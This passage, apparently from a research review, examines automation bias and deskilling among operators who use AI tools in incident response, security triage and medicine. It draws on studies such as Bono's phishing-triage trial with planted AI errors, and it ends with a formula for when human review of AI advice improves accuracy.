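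Cost and speed targets make a recommendation even harder to refuse. The administrator who sets a 9 GB minimum to protect the Monday billing run may work for a company that publishes a monthly list of programs that use more memory than the autoscaler recommends. Her program will then be on the list every month, but the crashes she prevented will not appear anywhere. Siddique describes a similar pressure from deadlines. Once managers have seen an AI tool produce a draft in minutes, they allow less time for the analysis, and the engineers have little time to look beyond the draft.

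In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a November 2025 conference talk, J. Paul Reed describes a hasty incident response in which an AI tool made looking for an expert seem unnecessary. Reed coordinates incident response at the company Chime and collects such stories from other engineers. In this one, a company was running two versions of the same service, one written in Java and one in Go. The Go version mishandled a rare case and left some data without labels. The responders did not know Go, so they had an AI tool translate the relevant Java code. They forgot to ask for tests, could not review the result properly, and deployed it, which caused a second incident. Reed thinks the AI-written code made the outage, which lasted days, two to three times longer, although he admits he cannot prove it. He is sure that the person coordinating the response would have looked for someone who knew Go if the team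 had mentioned that it was using AI.

### Joining after the tool has framed the incident

An operator who takes over from an automatic system starts with less knowledge than one who was already in control. Bainbridge writes that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over quickly from a machine doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information.

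In *AI Coded It, AI Shipped It, Who Owns It?*, a blog post for PagerDuty, which sells alerting software, Bird (2026) imagines an engineer whose phone rings at 3:47 a.m. one day in 2027. One AI agent wrote the code that has failed, another released it, and a third has tried and failed to repair it. Suppose the third agent restarted the service, added servers and sent some traffic to another region. The restart erased the memory contents that would have shown a leak, so the engineer can no longer check for one. The graphs now mix the effects of the fault with those of the attempted repairs. The agent's summary rules out the database, so she begins with the network. The agent has therefore chosen her starting point, even though she may be free to choose every later step.

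A team of responders needs what Hochstein calls common ground, a shared and current understanding of the harm to customers, the explanations under consideration, and who is working on what. Hochstein says an AI tool is very useful to someone who joins late and asks for a summary. But the summary soon goes out of date as the situation changes, and the newcomer may not realise this. Someone has to notice when a colleague is stuck or working from old information and step in. In February 2026, Hochstein knew of no tool that attempted this. He would welcome one, and he expects AI agents to be effective members of a response team in the meantime.

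Reed explains why an automated responder makes coordination harder. Operators can interrupt a human colleague and redirect them to something more urgent, and people who work together can often predict one another's actions. Operators often cannot tell what an automated system is responding to, or stop it midway. A script can seem unpredictable during an outage even if it looks predictable in a review the next day.

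### The work that automation leaves over

Bainbridge's best-known argument explains why joining late and losing skill tend to go together. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, an arbitrary collection of duties that includes taking over when the automation fails. That usually happens when something unusual is wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average, but the automation has removed the everyday work that maintained that skill. Today this is often called the leftover principle. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response*, which reports a discussion among incident specialists including Reed, applies it to software operations, where AI handles the familiar failures and people handle the unusual ones.

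For example, a team of five engineers might share 100 incidents a year. Each engineer handles 20, of which perhaps 18 are routine and two are hard. If a tool resolves all the routine incidents, each engineer handles only the two hard ones. Their workload falls sharply, which is a benefit, but they used to learn how the system behaves from the routine incidents, and they now face the hard ones with a tenth of the practice.

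Knowledge of this kind is hard to teach in a classroom because, according to Bainbridge, it develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. She was concerned that the first automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Elizabeth, in *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them*, a newsletter from the monitoring company SigNoz, uses the term "never-skilling" for juniors who never learn what their seniors are forgetting. Palcuie also worries about motivation, since engineers woken by a fault have a strong reason to fix it permanently but lose that reason if an agent quietly handles the fault every night.

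### Has anyone measured the loss?

The most direct measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 examinations that 19 doctors carried out without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced the software and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so other changes between them may explain part of the drop. Sánchez treats it as a signal that needs confirming.

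A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI software in colonoscopies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

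| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced (100–1,000 earlier examinations) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they used the software was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results before and after using it were almost the same. The trial could have missed a modest change. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to roughly 23% and a rise to roughly 31%. Some less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

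The Polish doctors were also still using AI in other examinations when Budzyń and colleagues recorded their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the tool is gone. That would be only partly reassuring for operations centres. An engineer who relies on an assistant every day and faces an outage on the day it fails is in the position of the Polish doctors, with no months of unaided work in which to recover. Neither result transfers directly, because spotting a growth on a screen is quite unlike working out why a payment service is slow.

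The literature on IT relies mainly on experience. Great Circle (2026) describes engineers whose understanding of their system is six months out of date when an incident occurs, because AI has been doing the troubleshooting that used to keep their knowledge current. Elizabeth relies on the Polish figures and a comparison with airline pilots. Neither measures operators before and after. Research on public incident reports, presented at QCon San Francisco (2024), found that people were very important in understanding and recovering from failures in automated systems. This supports the claim that operators need troubleshooting skills, but it doesn't show whether they are losing them.

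Ordinary incident records could easily mislead anyone trying to learn whether a tool weakens engineers' skills. Suppose 90 routine incidents take 20 minutes each and 10 hard ones take three hours each, an average of 36 minutes. Once a tool handles the routine ones, the average for the incidents left to people rises to three hours, even if every engineer is as good as before. A fair test would have engineers diagnose comparable prepared faults without the tool, before and after several months of using it.

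### Practice as a remedy

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. If that wasn't possible, she suggested they practise on a simulator. Some operators evidently wanted to work by hand, since she knew of one automated plant where the night shift switched the process to manual whenever no managers were present.

Software teams run game days, exercises in which engineers deliberately break something and practise repairing it. Reed recommends them because they give responders prepared ways to gain time during a real outage. Elizabeth would also reserve some real incidents for people, including incidents that the AI could resolve. That gives more realistic practice, but customers face a longer disruption if the repair takes longer, so it suits minor faults better than serious ones.

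Bainbridge notes that drills cannot simulate unknown faults, so training has to teach general strategies for solving problems. Following written procedures is not enough either, since operators are there to deal with what the procedures leave out. In Thoughtful Technologist's *The Root Cause of Never Learning*, the resilience engineer Adrian Hornsby, who spent nine years at AWS, complains that organisations have put a decade into game days and similar exercises and still have the same incidents. Part of the reason may be what they practise, since a drill that breaks one server teaches little about how a system's parts interact. Hochstein argues in *Synthesis is harder than analysis* that the tougher incidents require this understanding, and that the industry has never treated it as an expertise worth building.

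### How tools widen the choice

The same tools also give operators options that they would not otherwise have. While Palcuie was reading logs by hand to explain a series of crashes, a colleague who had been on the team for two or three months and had no on-call training pointed Claude at the same logs. The colleague had the file, the line number and the error message before Palcuie had finished two pages. Without the tool, the newcomer would probably have only watched. The less experienced of the Norwegian doctors also gained the most while they had the software.

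Removing toil also matters. An engineer woken twice in a night is in poor shape to weigh alternatives, and a tool that has collected the evidence before she reaches her laptop gives her more time to think. Palcuie considers summaries for the next shift the least complicated benefit, because the incoming engineer can read one paragraph with links instead of several hundred messages. Reed, despite his warnings, would like AI to do the quick work so that people can use the time saved to be thorough.

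Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect operators' expertise to shift from manual work to governing the architecture of the whole system. Operators who write good limits for an automated system may well control more than they did by typing commands. But Bainbridge's argument suggests that if knowledge of a system comes from working on it, the people who write the limits will need another way to acquire that knowledge once the manual work has gone.

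Hochstein also sees less danger in AI diagnosis than in AI-written incident reports. In a passage quoted in Elezea's *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026), he argues that a diagnosis either helps to resolve the incident or doesn't, whereas a report isn't tested in this way. His argument is fair for advice that fails outright, but weaker when a wrong diagnosis leads to a repair that works for another reason, as when a rollback happens to clear a program's memory.

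### Telling influence from distortion

A tool can change an operator's mind without interfering with her judgement, as good colleagues often do. A useful test is whether she would still endorse her choice after learning which options the tool left out, how often it is wrong in similar cases, and what cost assumptions its advice relies on.

A new engineer might add servers because Claude has mistaken a cache failure for rising demand. The advice does not mention repairing the cache, and she does not know how often Palcuie has had to correct Claude. It also presents extra servers as a harmless first step, although they take up computing capacity and leave the fault in place. If she knew all this, she would probably reverse her decision, so the advice distorted it. She might still add servers to keep customers online while someone repaired the cache, but she would have a different reason and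 would know that the work was unfinished.

Palcuie's own decision on New Year's Eve passes the test, because he could reasonably make the same call again with everything in front of him. Claude's finding of fraud led him to involve the abuse team, when he would otherwise have filed the server errors as an ordinary bug. He could also have waited until morning. He gives no error rate for such findings, but calling the team would be reasonable even if only one in five were right. The call would take up part of a few colleagues' evening, while about 3,800 more suspicious accounts were ready to be used. He could also check the evidence himself, because the accounts had signed up at about nine a minute and the active ones were all sending exactly 22 images.

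The test requires information that operators seldom have, especially the error rate for similar cases, and nobody can list every option that a tool left out. It also works only if the operator can judge what she is shown. A trainee who has seen only the capacity explanation might endorse adding servers even with the cache repair listed beside it, because she would not know what a failed cache looks like. Her endorsement would mean little until she had diagnosed a few such faults on her own.

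## What do operators do when the tool is wrong?

A new engineer who asks Claude for advice and then adds servers during a cache failure might have made the same mistake without it. Researchers can measure how much a tool contributes to such mistakes by giving it to one group, planting errors in its output, and comparing that group's decisions with those of people working without it. Few experiments of this kind involve people who run live systems. The closest is a trial of an AI agent for security analysts.

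### Phishing emails with planted errors

A phishing email impersonates a trusted sender to trick the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. Employees of a large company may report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, and analysts have to find the real attacks among them. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent judges each email and writes a short justification. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested the agent with 167 professional analysts from outside the company. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was testing its own product.

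Bono started with 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, of which experts judged 11 to be attacks and 82 harmless. Each analyst reviewed a queue of 25 and gave one final answer per email, after looking at as many screenshots, links and attachments as they wished. They earned between $35 and $85, depending on speed and accuracy. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The 52 in the control group saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. Another 56 saw the AI agent's verdict and justification for each email, with the emails it had flagged as malicious first. The remaining 59 saw the emails in the same order but did not know that an agent had chosen it.

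The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to make up errors. For an attack that impersonated Microsoft 365, for example, he changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached the justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each queue contained one attack that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email that it had supposedly flagged. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of the others were correct.

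Bono calculates that analysts who used the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. Their F1 score, which combines the share of attacks they caught with the share of their accusations that were right, rose by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93. Both figures assume that the agent makes no mistakes, as on the original 93 emails, and that analysts open only the emails it flags. The product closes the reports it judges harmless, but in the trial analysts went through the whole queue, and Bono worked out the gains afterwards from their times and answers on the flagged emails. If the agent catches 80% of attacks and is right in 80% of its accusations, and attacks make up a fifth of the queue, the gain in attacks found per minute falls to 3.1 times. About four-fifths of that gain comes from the emails that analysts never have to open.

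The table compares the analysts who saw the verdicts with the control group, who judged the same kinds of email without them.

| Type of email | Analysts' answer | Control group | Analysts who saw the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly flagged | Malicious (right) | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | Harmless (right) | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Malicious (wrong) | 48% | 54% |
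| Attack, wrongly cleared | Harmless (wrong) | 17% | 46% |

When the agent cleared an attack, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict also missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group. These misses are omission errors, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. When the agent flagged a harmless email, the analysts who saw its verdict were wrong slightly more often than the control group, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

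Bono concludes that analysts were "not prone to rubber-stamping" the agent's malicious verdicts, noting that they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. That fits the figures for flagged emails. But he also reports that analysts were less diligent with emails the agent had cleared, and he takes this as a reason not to show them those emails at all. The phrase about rubber-stamping is misleading on its own, because the trial's clearest behavioural finding is that analysts accepted the agent's verdicts that emails were safe.

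The finding about false alarms is also less certain than it may appear, because each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind. The 54% and 48% represent about 30 of 56 analysts and 25 of 52. By a rough calculation, the true effect of a false alarm could range from 13 percentage points fewer mistakes to 25 points more. The trial therefore can't rule out a commission effect almost as large as the omission effect.

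The order of the queue may also have contributed to the omissions. Analysts who were given the verdicts saw the flagged emails first, and the cleared attack was among the 20 emails that followed, nearly all of them harmless. Some analysts may have stopped expecting attacks by then. A comparison with the group that had the same order without the verdicts could show how much the order mattered, but Bono's table of errors leaves that group out.

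### Was it bias, or sensible reliance?

Some of the extra misses may have come from analysts relying on the agent about as much as they should have. Bono's scoring gave four points for catching an attack and one for recognising a harmless email, so calling an email malicious gave the better expected score whenever the chance of an attack was above one in five. Exactly one email in five across the whole queue was an attack, so a control analyst who guessed that share correctly would need only a slight suspicion to call an email malicious. Among the emails the agent had cleared, only one in 20 was an attack. An analyst who believed the stated 95% would reasonably want evidence almost five times as strong as the control analyst's before contradicting the agent.

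Relying on the agent also improved results under that scoring. Each queue contained 19 harmless emails that the agent had correctly cleared, and analysts who saw its verdicts wrongly flagged about four fewer of them than the control group did. However, they also missed about 0.3 more attacks per queue. That tradeoff is worthwhile unless a missed attack does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. It probably does at a company where one stolen password can open the payroll system. Analysts whose reliance on the agent suits the trial may therefore rely on it too much at work.

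The same analysts also relied on the agent too little. They called 12% of the correctly flagged attacks harmless. Each queue had four such attacks, so the average analyst missed about half an attack by overruling a correct verdict, and about another half by accepting the wrong one. The control group missed more of those four attacks, so the agent helped there. But managers who worry only about blind acceptance would overlook about half of the attacks that these analysts missed.

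### Nurses and the red bar

In the phishing trial, analysts had to open a folder to see the evidence. In a larger experiment at Ohio State University, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods put the evidence and the AI's prediction on the same screen. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed 10 past intensive care cases and rated how worried they were about the patient. Sometimes they saw only the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. At other times they also saw an AI-generated percentage for the risk of an emergency, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both.

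*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53–67% better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96–120% worse with the most misleading ones. The researchers measured performance as the gap between participants' average concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and for those who were not, so a fall can exceed 100%. If the gap is three points without AI, a 100% fall closes it, and a 120% fall means that participants rate their concern 0.6 points higher for the safe patients than for the real emergencies.

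The annotations did little to prevent this. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the prediction as a solid red bar. According to Rayo, the bar overwhelmed any effect of the annotations, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. An engineer reading an AI diagnosis with a log excerpt beneath it is in a similar position, although she can usually run further queries and the participants could not.

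Morey, Rayo and Woods expected the nurses and the algorithm to complement each other, because the algorithm struggled with cases that unaided nurses found easy. But when participants saw a misleading prediction, they got those easy cases wrong. Follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, so they had no reason to look harder. The researchers do not attribute the errors to laziness. If they are right, telling people to stay vigilant will achieve little.

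Averages can hide the harm. If a tool improved judgement by 60% in nine cases out of ten and worsened it by 110% in the tenth, judgement would still be 43% better on average than with no tool. A buyer who relied on that average would expect the tool to help, and would be right for most patients but badly wrong for a few. The researchers therefore want test results reported separately for strong, mediocre and poor AI performance.

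The experiment is a limited guide to operations centres. Most participants were students, who took part through a course, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how professionals differ. Participants rated each case once and could not consult a colleague or wait for the next reading.

### From the cockpit to the microscope

Mosier and Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in aviation. Skitka and colleagues later distinguished omission errors from commission errors, which correspond to the two kinds of planted error in the phishing trial. The automation in the early studies was far simpler than today's tools, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people in aviation and in monitoring tasks still overlooked problems that a system without any AI had failed to flag, and acted on its wrong advice. The effect therefore doesn't require fluent prose or apparent intelligence,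 though these may add to it.

Most of the later measurements come from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI estimate beside each one. The AI improved their results overall, but wrong AI estimates led experts to abandon correct judgements they had made alone at a rate of about 7%. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6–11%.

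This 7% and the 46% in the phishing trial count different things. Rosbach and colleagues count only the cases where an expert changed a correct answer. Bono counts every analyst who missed the attack, including those who would have missed it anyway, which his control group suggests was about 17%. The pathologists had also already judged the same images once, which may have protected them. A 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, which Rosbach and colleagues cite, gives a figure closer in kind to Bono's. It found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

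Estimates on a scale also let researchers measure how far advice moves people. If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60%, and the expert settles on 50%, she has moved halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. Among the pathologists, the AI's estimate counted for almost as much as their own first estimate. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually wise, so this is not necessarily a bias. In studies of advice in general, people tend to move only about 30% of the way, which is too little if the adviser is competent. Relying on advice becomes a problem when people give bad advice the same weight as good advice.

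### Operators who ignored the advice

Participants in a simulated control room were more inclined to neglect a tool than to obey it. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) had 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, run a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. After an hour's training, each volunteer dealt with three faults of increasing difficulty. In the first, a pressure controller failed and they had to operate a valve by hand. In the last, a temperature controller and the manual control for the cooling water both failed, and they had to keep the reactor from overheating.

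Four groups had different levels of support. The first had paper procedures and an unsorted list of alarms. The second had the same procedures with the alarms sorted by importance, and the third had sorted alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth also had an AI system that suggested what to do.

In the fourth group, several participants did not notice the AI's suggestions at first. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they saw they had no time to follow a procedure in full. Others tried to follow both at once, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. The suggestions mostly repeated the procedures, so the apparent conflict came largely from reading the same guidance in two forms. Participants who did follow the AI sometimes skipped crucial steps and failed to solve the problem.

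Amazu and colleagues also saw people abandon correct recommendations because nothing on the screen confirmed that their actions were working. A valve takes time to change the pressure in a tank, and participants who saw no change concluded that the advice had failed and tried another procedure, which was sometimes the wrong one. The same could easily happen in a cloud service, where a rollback may take several minutes to reach every server.

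This is evidence of under-reliance, but Amazu and colleagues observed the participants and did not plant any wrong suggestions, so their account cannot show whether ignoring the AI would also have protected participants from its mistakes. The students had known the system for an hour, so their caution may have come more from inexperience with the tool than from scepticism about it. They did not defer to people much either. In the third scenario a supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm, and none of them attended to that alarm alone.

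### What on-call engineers do

A search of preprints since mid-2024 found no controlled experiment that gave on-call engineers wrong AI diagnoses and recorded what they did. The evidence about these engineers comes from interviews, user studies and incident records, and little of it concerns AI errors.

*CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models explain cloud incidents from written reports, includes a case in which users could not upload files. A model correctly identified file upload as the affected component but attributed the failure to a vague problem with the "backend service, API, or database". The real cause was a configuration change in the load balancer, which distributes incoming traffic. Automatic scoring still gave the answer high marks because it shared many words with the correct one. An engineer could also overrate the answer, because she can see that uploads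 are failing and may therefore trust the rest of the diagnosis.

*JustDiag!* (2026), which presents a diagnosis tool that displays its evidence and the alternatives, warns that too much trust could spread wrong diagnoses in production. This concern is reasonable, but it is not a measured result.

The most informative interviews come from *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026), a small study of an assistant that investigates Kubernetes alerts and posts its diagnosis in the team's chat channel but cannot change anything. The researchers deliberately caused ten faults in a test cluster, and ARGUS named the correct root cause each time. Its proposed repairs were less reliable. In one case, a program could not start because its image (the packaged file that Kubernetes runs) did not exist under the name given. ARGUS suggested a command to look for the image in Amazon's registry, although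 the image came from a different registry, Docker Hub.

Senja and colleagues then showed a selection of these reports to six on-call engineers at a partner company. All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but doubted the recommended fixes. One said they would trust the report completely if it left out the fixes. Given the tool's record, the engineers were right to trust the diagnoses more than the fixes. But the diagnoses they saw were correct, so the interviews don't show whether they would have noticed a wrong one. The phishing analysts relaxed their scrutiny where they believed the agent was most reliable, and engineers who fully trust the diagnoses could do the same.

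Two episodes from the interviews suggest how this might happen. One engineer, on reading that an image was missing, skipped the usual check in Kubernetes and went straight to the company's Amazon account. This saved time because the report was right. Another described a real incident in which ARGUS correctly reported that an image could not be downloaded but could not identify the cause. An automatic clean-up rule had deleted the image from the registry, which ARGUS could not access. The report did not indicate that its explanation was incomplete.

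The scoring of the ten reports also accidentally tested how easily people accept wrong advice. Two raters judged whether each diagnosis was correct, whether the evidence supported it, and whether an engineer could act on the fix. An experienced on-call engineer then reviewed the scores and lowered four that both raters had set at the top mark, including those for the command for the wrong registry and for a suggestion to check the connection to Vault, a password store that the evidence never mentioned. The raters missed these faults even though they were looking for faults and had no outage to worry about. This is only a handful of scores, but it suggests that agreement between two people with similar backgrounds is weak protection against wrong advice.

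The studies of speed are more encouraging, though they weren't designed to detect mistakes. Nissist, a tool that works from troubleshooting guides, reduced the time to resolve simple incidents by 98.93% compared with manual work, according to *Nissist* (2024). The study included equal numbers of attempts at each incident with and without the tool, and measured time, the number of exchanges with the tool, and how often a person had to step in. An engineer who promptly carried out an unnecessary step would have looked efficient on most of these measures. A written guide already contained the answer to these incidents, so much of the saving is time that engineers would have spent finding the right page.

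*Diviner* (2026) describes a diagnosis agent used on large-scale infrastructure and covers several thousand real incidents. With the agent's help, the median time from detection to mitigation was about a third of the median without it, and the engineering effort before mitigation was about 15% lower. Neither figure comes from a randomised comparison, and differences in staffing or in the mix of incidents may explain part of both. The gap between the figures hints at this, since cutting the length of comparable incidents by two-thirds would probably save more than 15% of the effort, although much of an incident is waiting, which takes no effort. The figures include any incidents the agent misdiagnosed. If the comparison is roughly fair, wrong diagnoses did less harm in total than correct ones did good, but the figures cannot show how bad the worst incidents were.

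### What makes wrong advice harder to resist

#### Time pressure and workload

Time pressure can push people towards the tool. Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists a time limit on half of the images. The pathologists did not reverse correct judgements more often under the limit, but when they did, their mistakes were larger because they moved closer to the AI's estimate. The AI also made up for some of the accuracy they lost by working quickly, so relying on it was partly sensible. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people depended more on automation when time was short, and another in which they depended on it less.

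The evidence on heavy workload is similarly mixed. Researchers have mostly linked automation bias to people doing several tasks at once, but it also appears when people have only one. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of checking the advice may matter in itself. An experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, supports this. People labelling data with AI suggestions corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. By the same logic, operators would refuse fewer wrong recommendations if the approval screen demanded a written reason for every refusal. Participants with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors.

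#### Experience

Pathologists who were experienced, or who had been confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. Confidence while working with the AI was associated with more reliance on it. A manager who asks engineers how sure they feel about an AI-assisted diagnosis may therefore be measuring how much they depend on the AI.

The nurse researchers are more doubtful about experience, and think that neither years in the job nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from the AI's mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public on an identification task in which an AI system sometimes gave wrong advice. On easy items, the predicted rate of following wrong advice in the study's model was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. A background in AI made no clear difference. The cadets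 differ from the public in many ways besides training, including how they were selected, so the study does not show what protected them.

Recent practice at a task may matter more than years of service. In the phishing trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8–9 percentage points more attacks than more experienced analysts. Bono thinks this is because junior analysts spend more of their day on reported phishing emails. If he is right, engineers who hand routine diagnosis to a tool may become easier to mislead as they become more senior.

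The people a tool helps most may also be the least able to catch its mistakes. Engineers who read the ARGUS reports estimated that the tool saved them two to five minutes on routine Kubernetes faults and 20–30 minutes on unfamiliar messaging faults. An engineer three months into the job said the report on one such messaging fault made the next step clear in a system that was entirely new to them. That engineer would have had little knowledge to check a wrong report against.

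#### Having something at stake

One explanation for automation bias is that participants in experiments do not care much about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. When experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker.

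The phishing trial fits this explanation poorly. Its participants were professionals doing a familiar task, and their pay depended partly on accuracy, yet they missed the cleared attack far more often than the control group. However, they were not protecting their own company, and nobody would ask them the next day why an attack had got through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect the size of the bias. None of the experiments described here compared participants who were accountable for their mistakes with participants who were not, so they don't show how much accountability helps. Accountability could also make the bias worse among on-call engineers, who may feel safer following the tool if they expect to justify every decision.

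#### What happened the first few times

Trust seems to depend heavily on a tool's early performance. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) showed simulated security alerts to people with technical backgrounds, some of whom were not professional analysts, along with advice from an AI system that was sometimes misleading. One group of participants gradually accepted more of the advice, decided faster, and began to describe their answers as obvious. Others became suspicious after an early error and kept checking and overruling the system long after it had started to give good advice. Once people had settled into either habit, they mostly kept it.

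Malamas and Koutras attribute the lasting suspicion to early exposure to errors, but they also write that every participant saw the same alerts in the same order. If so, the two groups had the same exposure, and the sceptics may have been the people who noticed the first mistake. This would still matter to an operations centre, because two engineers on one team could draw opposite lessons from the same week with a new tool.

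Participants, including some who had been sceptical until then, also accepted firm advice more readily than hedged advice. How a tool should express its confidence is therefore a design question. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that there is little empirical research on how confidence signals affect security analysts' decisions, especially where one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other.

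## When does a human check improve the outcome?

A reviewer who checks a tool's advice will stop some of its mistakes and reverse some of its correct answers. The check is worth having only if stopping the mistakes helps more than reversing the correct answers hurts. A short formula gives this condition for yes-or-no recommendations, such as whether an email is an attack or whether the latest release caused an outage, where rejecting a wrong answer always leaves the right one.

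Suppose the tool is right with probability *p*. The reviewer catches a wrong recommendation with probability *d* and overturns a right one with probability *f*. The final answer is right if the tool was right and she left its answer alone, or if the tool was wrong and she caught it:

joint accuracy = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Without her, accuracy would be *p*. Her review adds (1 − *p*)*d* and takes away *pf*, so it helps only when

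*d*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

The right-hand side is the number of correct recommendations for each wrong one. A tool that is correct 80% of the time makes four correct recommendations for every wrong one, so the reviewer has four chances to introduce an error for each chance to fix one. Her review improves the outcome only if she is more than four times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a correct one.

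If the reviewer never errs, *d* is 1 and *f* is 0, and her check always helps. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) deliberately assumes an error-free reviewer to study which cases a company should send to people. A company that plans staffing on the same assumption will overestimate how much review helps.

### The phishing trial's rates

In Bono's trial, analysts judged emails for which some of the AI agent's verdicts were planted errors. The trial provides every rate the formula needs. The following calculation, which Bono does not make, uses his published rates.

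| | "Malicious" verdicts | "Not malicious" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right (*p*) | 80% | 95% |
| Analyst catches a wrong verdict (*d*) | 46% | 54% |
| Analyst overturns a right verdict (*f*) | 12% | 14% |
| *d*/*f* achieved | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| *d*/*f* needed | 4 | 19 |
| Joint accuracy | 79.6% | 84.4% |

For "malicious" verdicts, the analysts' review left accuracy level with the tool's 80%. For "not malicious" verdicts, it lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. The tool was right in 95% of these verdicts, and the analysts overturned 14% of the right ones. At that rate, even an analyst who caught every wrongly cleared attack would have reached only 86.7% accuracy. An analyst who caught 54% of those attacks (*d*) would need to overturn fewer than 2.8% of the right verdicts (*f*) to avoid lowering accuracy.

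The tool still helped the analysts. Under the trial's scoring, a perfect analyst would earn 40 points on a queue of 25 emails. Based on their rates, the control group would earn about 29 points and the analysts who saw the tool's verdicts about 33. An analyst who copied every verdict without opening an email would earn 35.

### When a missed attack costs more than a false alarm

Accuracy gives missed attacks and false alarms equal weight, although security teams don't consider them equally bad. Suppose the agent marks 100 emails as safe, but five are attacks. The team could close them all unread, have analysts review them with the agent's verdict visible, or have analysts review them without seeing it.

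| Treatment of 100 cleared emails | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opens them | 5 | 0 |
| Analysts see the verdict | 2.3 | 13.3 |
| Analysts do not see the verdict | 0.9 | 33.3 |

Reviewing the emails with the verdict catches 2.7 attacks and raises 13.3 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a missed attack is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. Hiding the verdict is worthwhile only if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as bad. The last row uses the control group's rates, and analysts who knew that attacks were this rare would probably catch fewer.

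Human review also takes time. Bono's analysts spent about 50 minutes on 25 emails, or two minutes each. (His table labels the times as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes.) At that rate, reviewing 100 cleared emails would take about three hours, or more than an hour for each extra attack found.

Bono argues for closing the emails an agent has cleared without having analysts read them, partly because analysts tend to agree with the agent. That reason is weak, since analysts caught more than half of the attacks the agent wrongly cleared. Saving analysts' time and avoiding false alarms are better reasons, but they may not persuade a company that loses a great deal from each missed attack.

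If a missed attack is worse than a false alarm, letting analysts overrule the tool's "malicious" verdicts would make the outcome worse. Among 100 such verdicts, the analysts would correct 9.2 false alarms but dismiss 9.6 real attacks. Someone must still open these emails to deal with any attack, but should need strong evidence before dismissing a verdict.

### How far to trust these rates

The rates come from a single paid session with an unfamiliar tool, and each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind. Sampling error in *d* alone could put joint accuracy for "malicious" verdicts anywhere from about 77% to 82%, so the review may have slightly helped or hurt.

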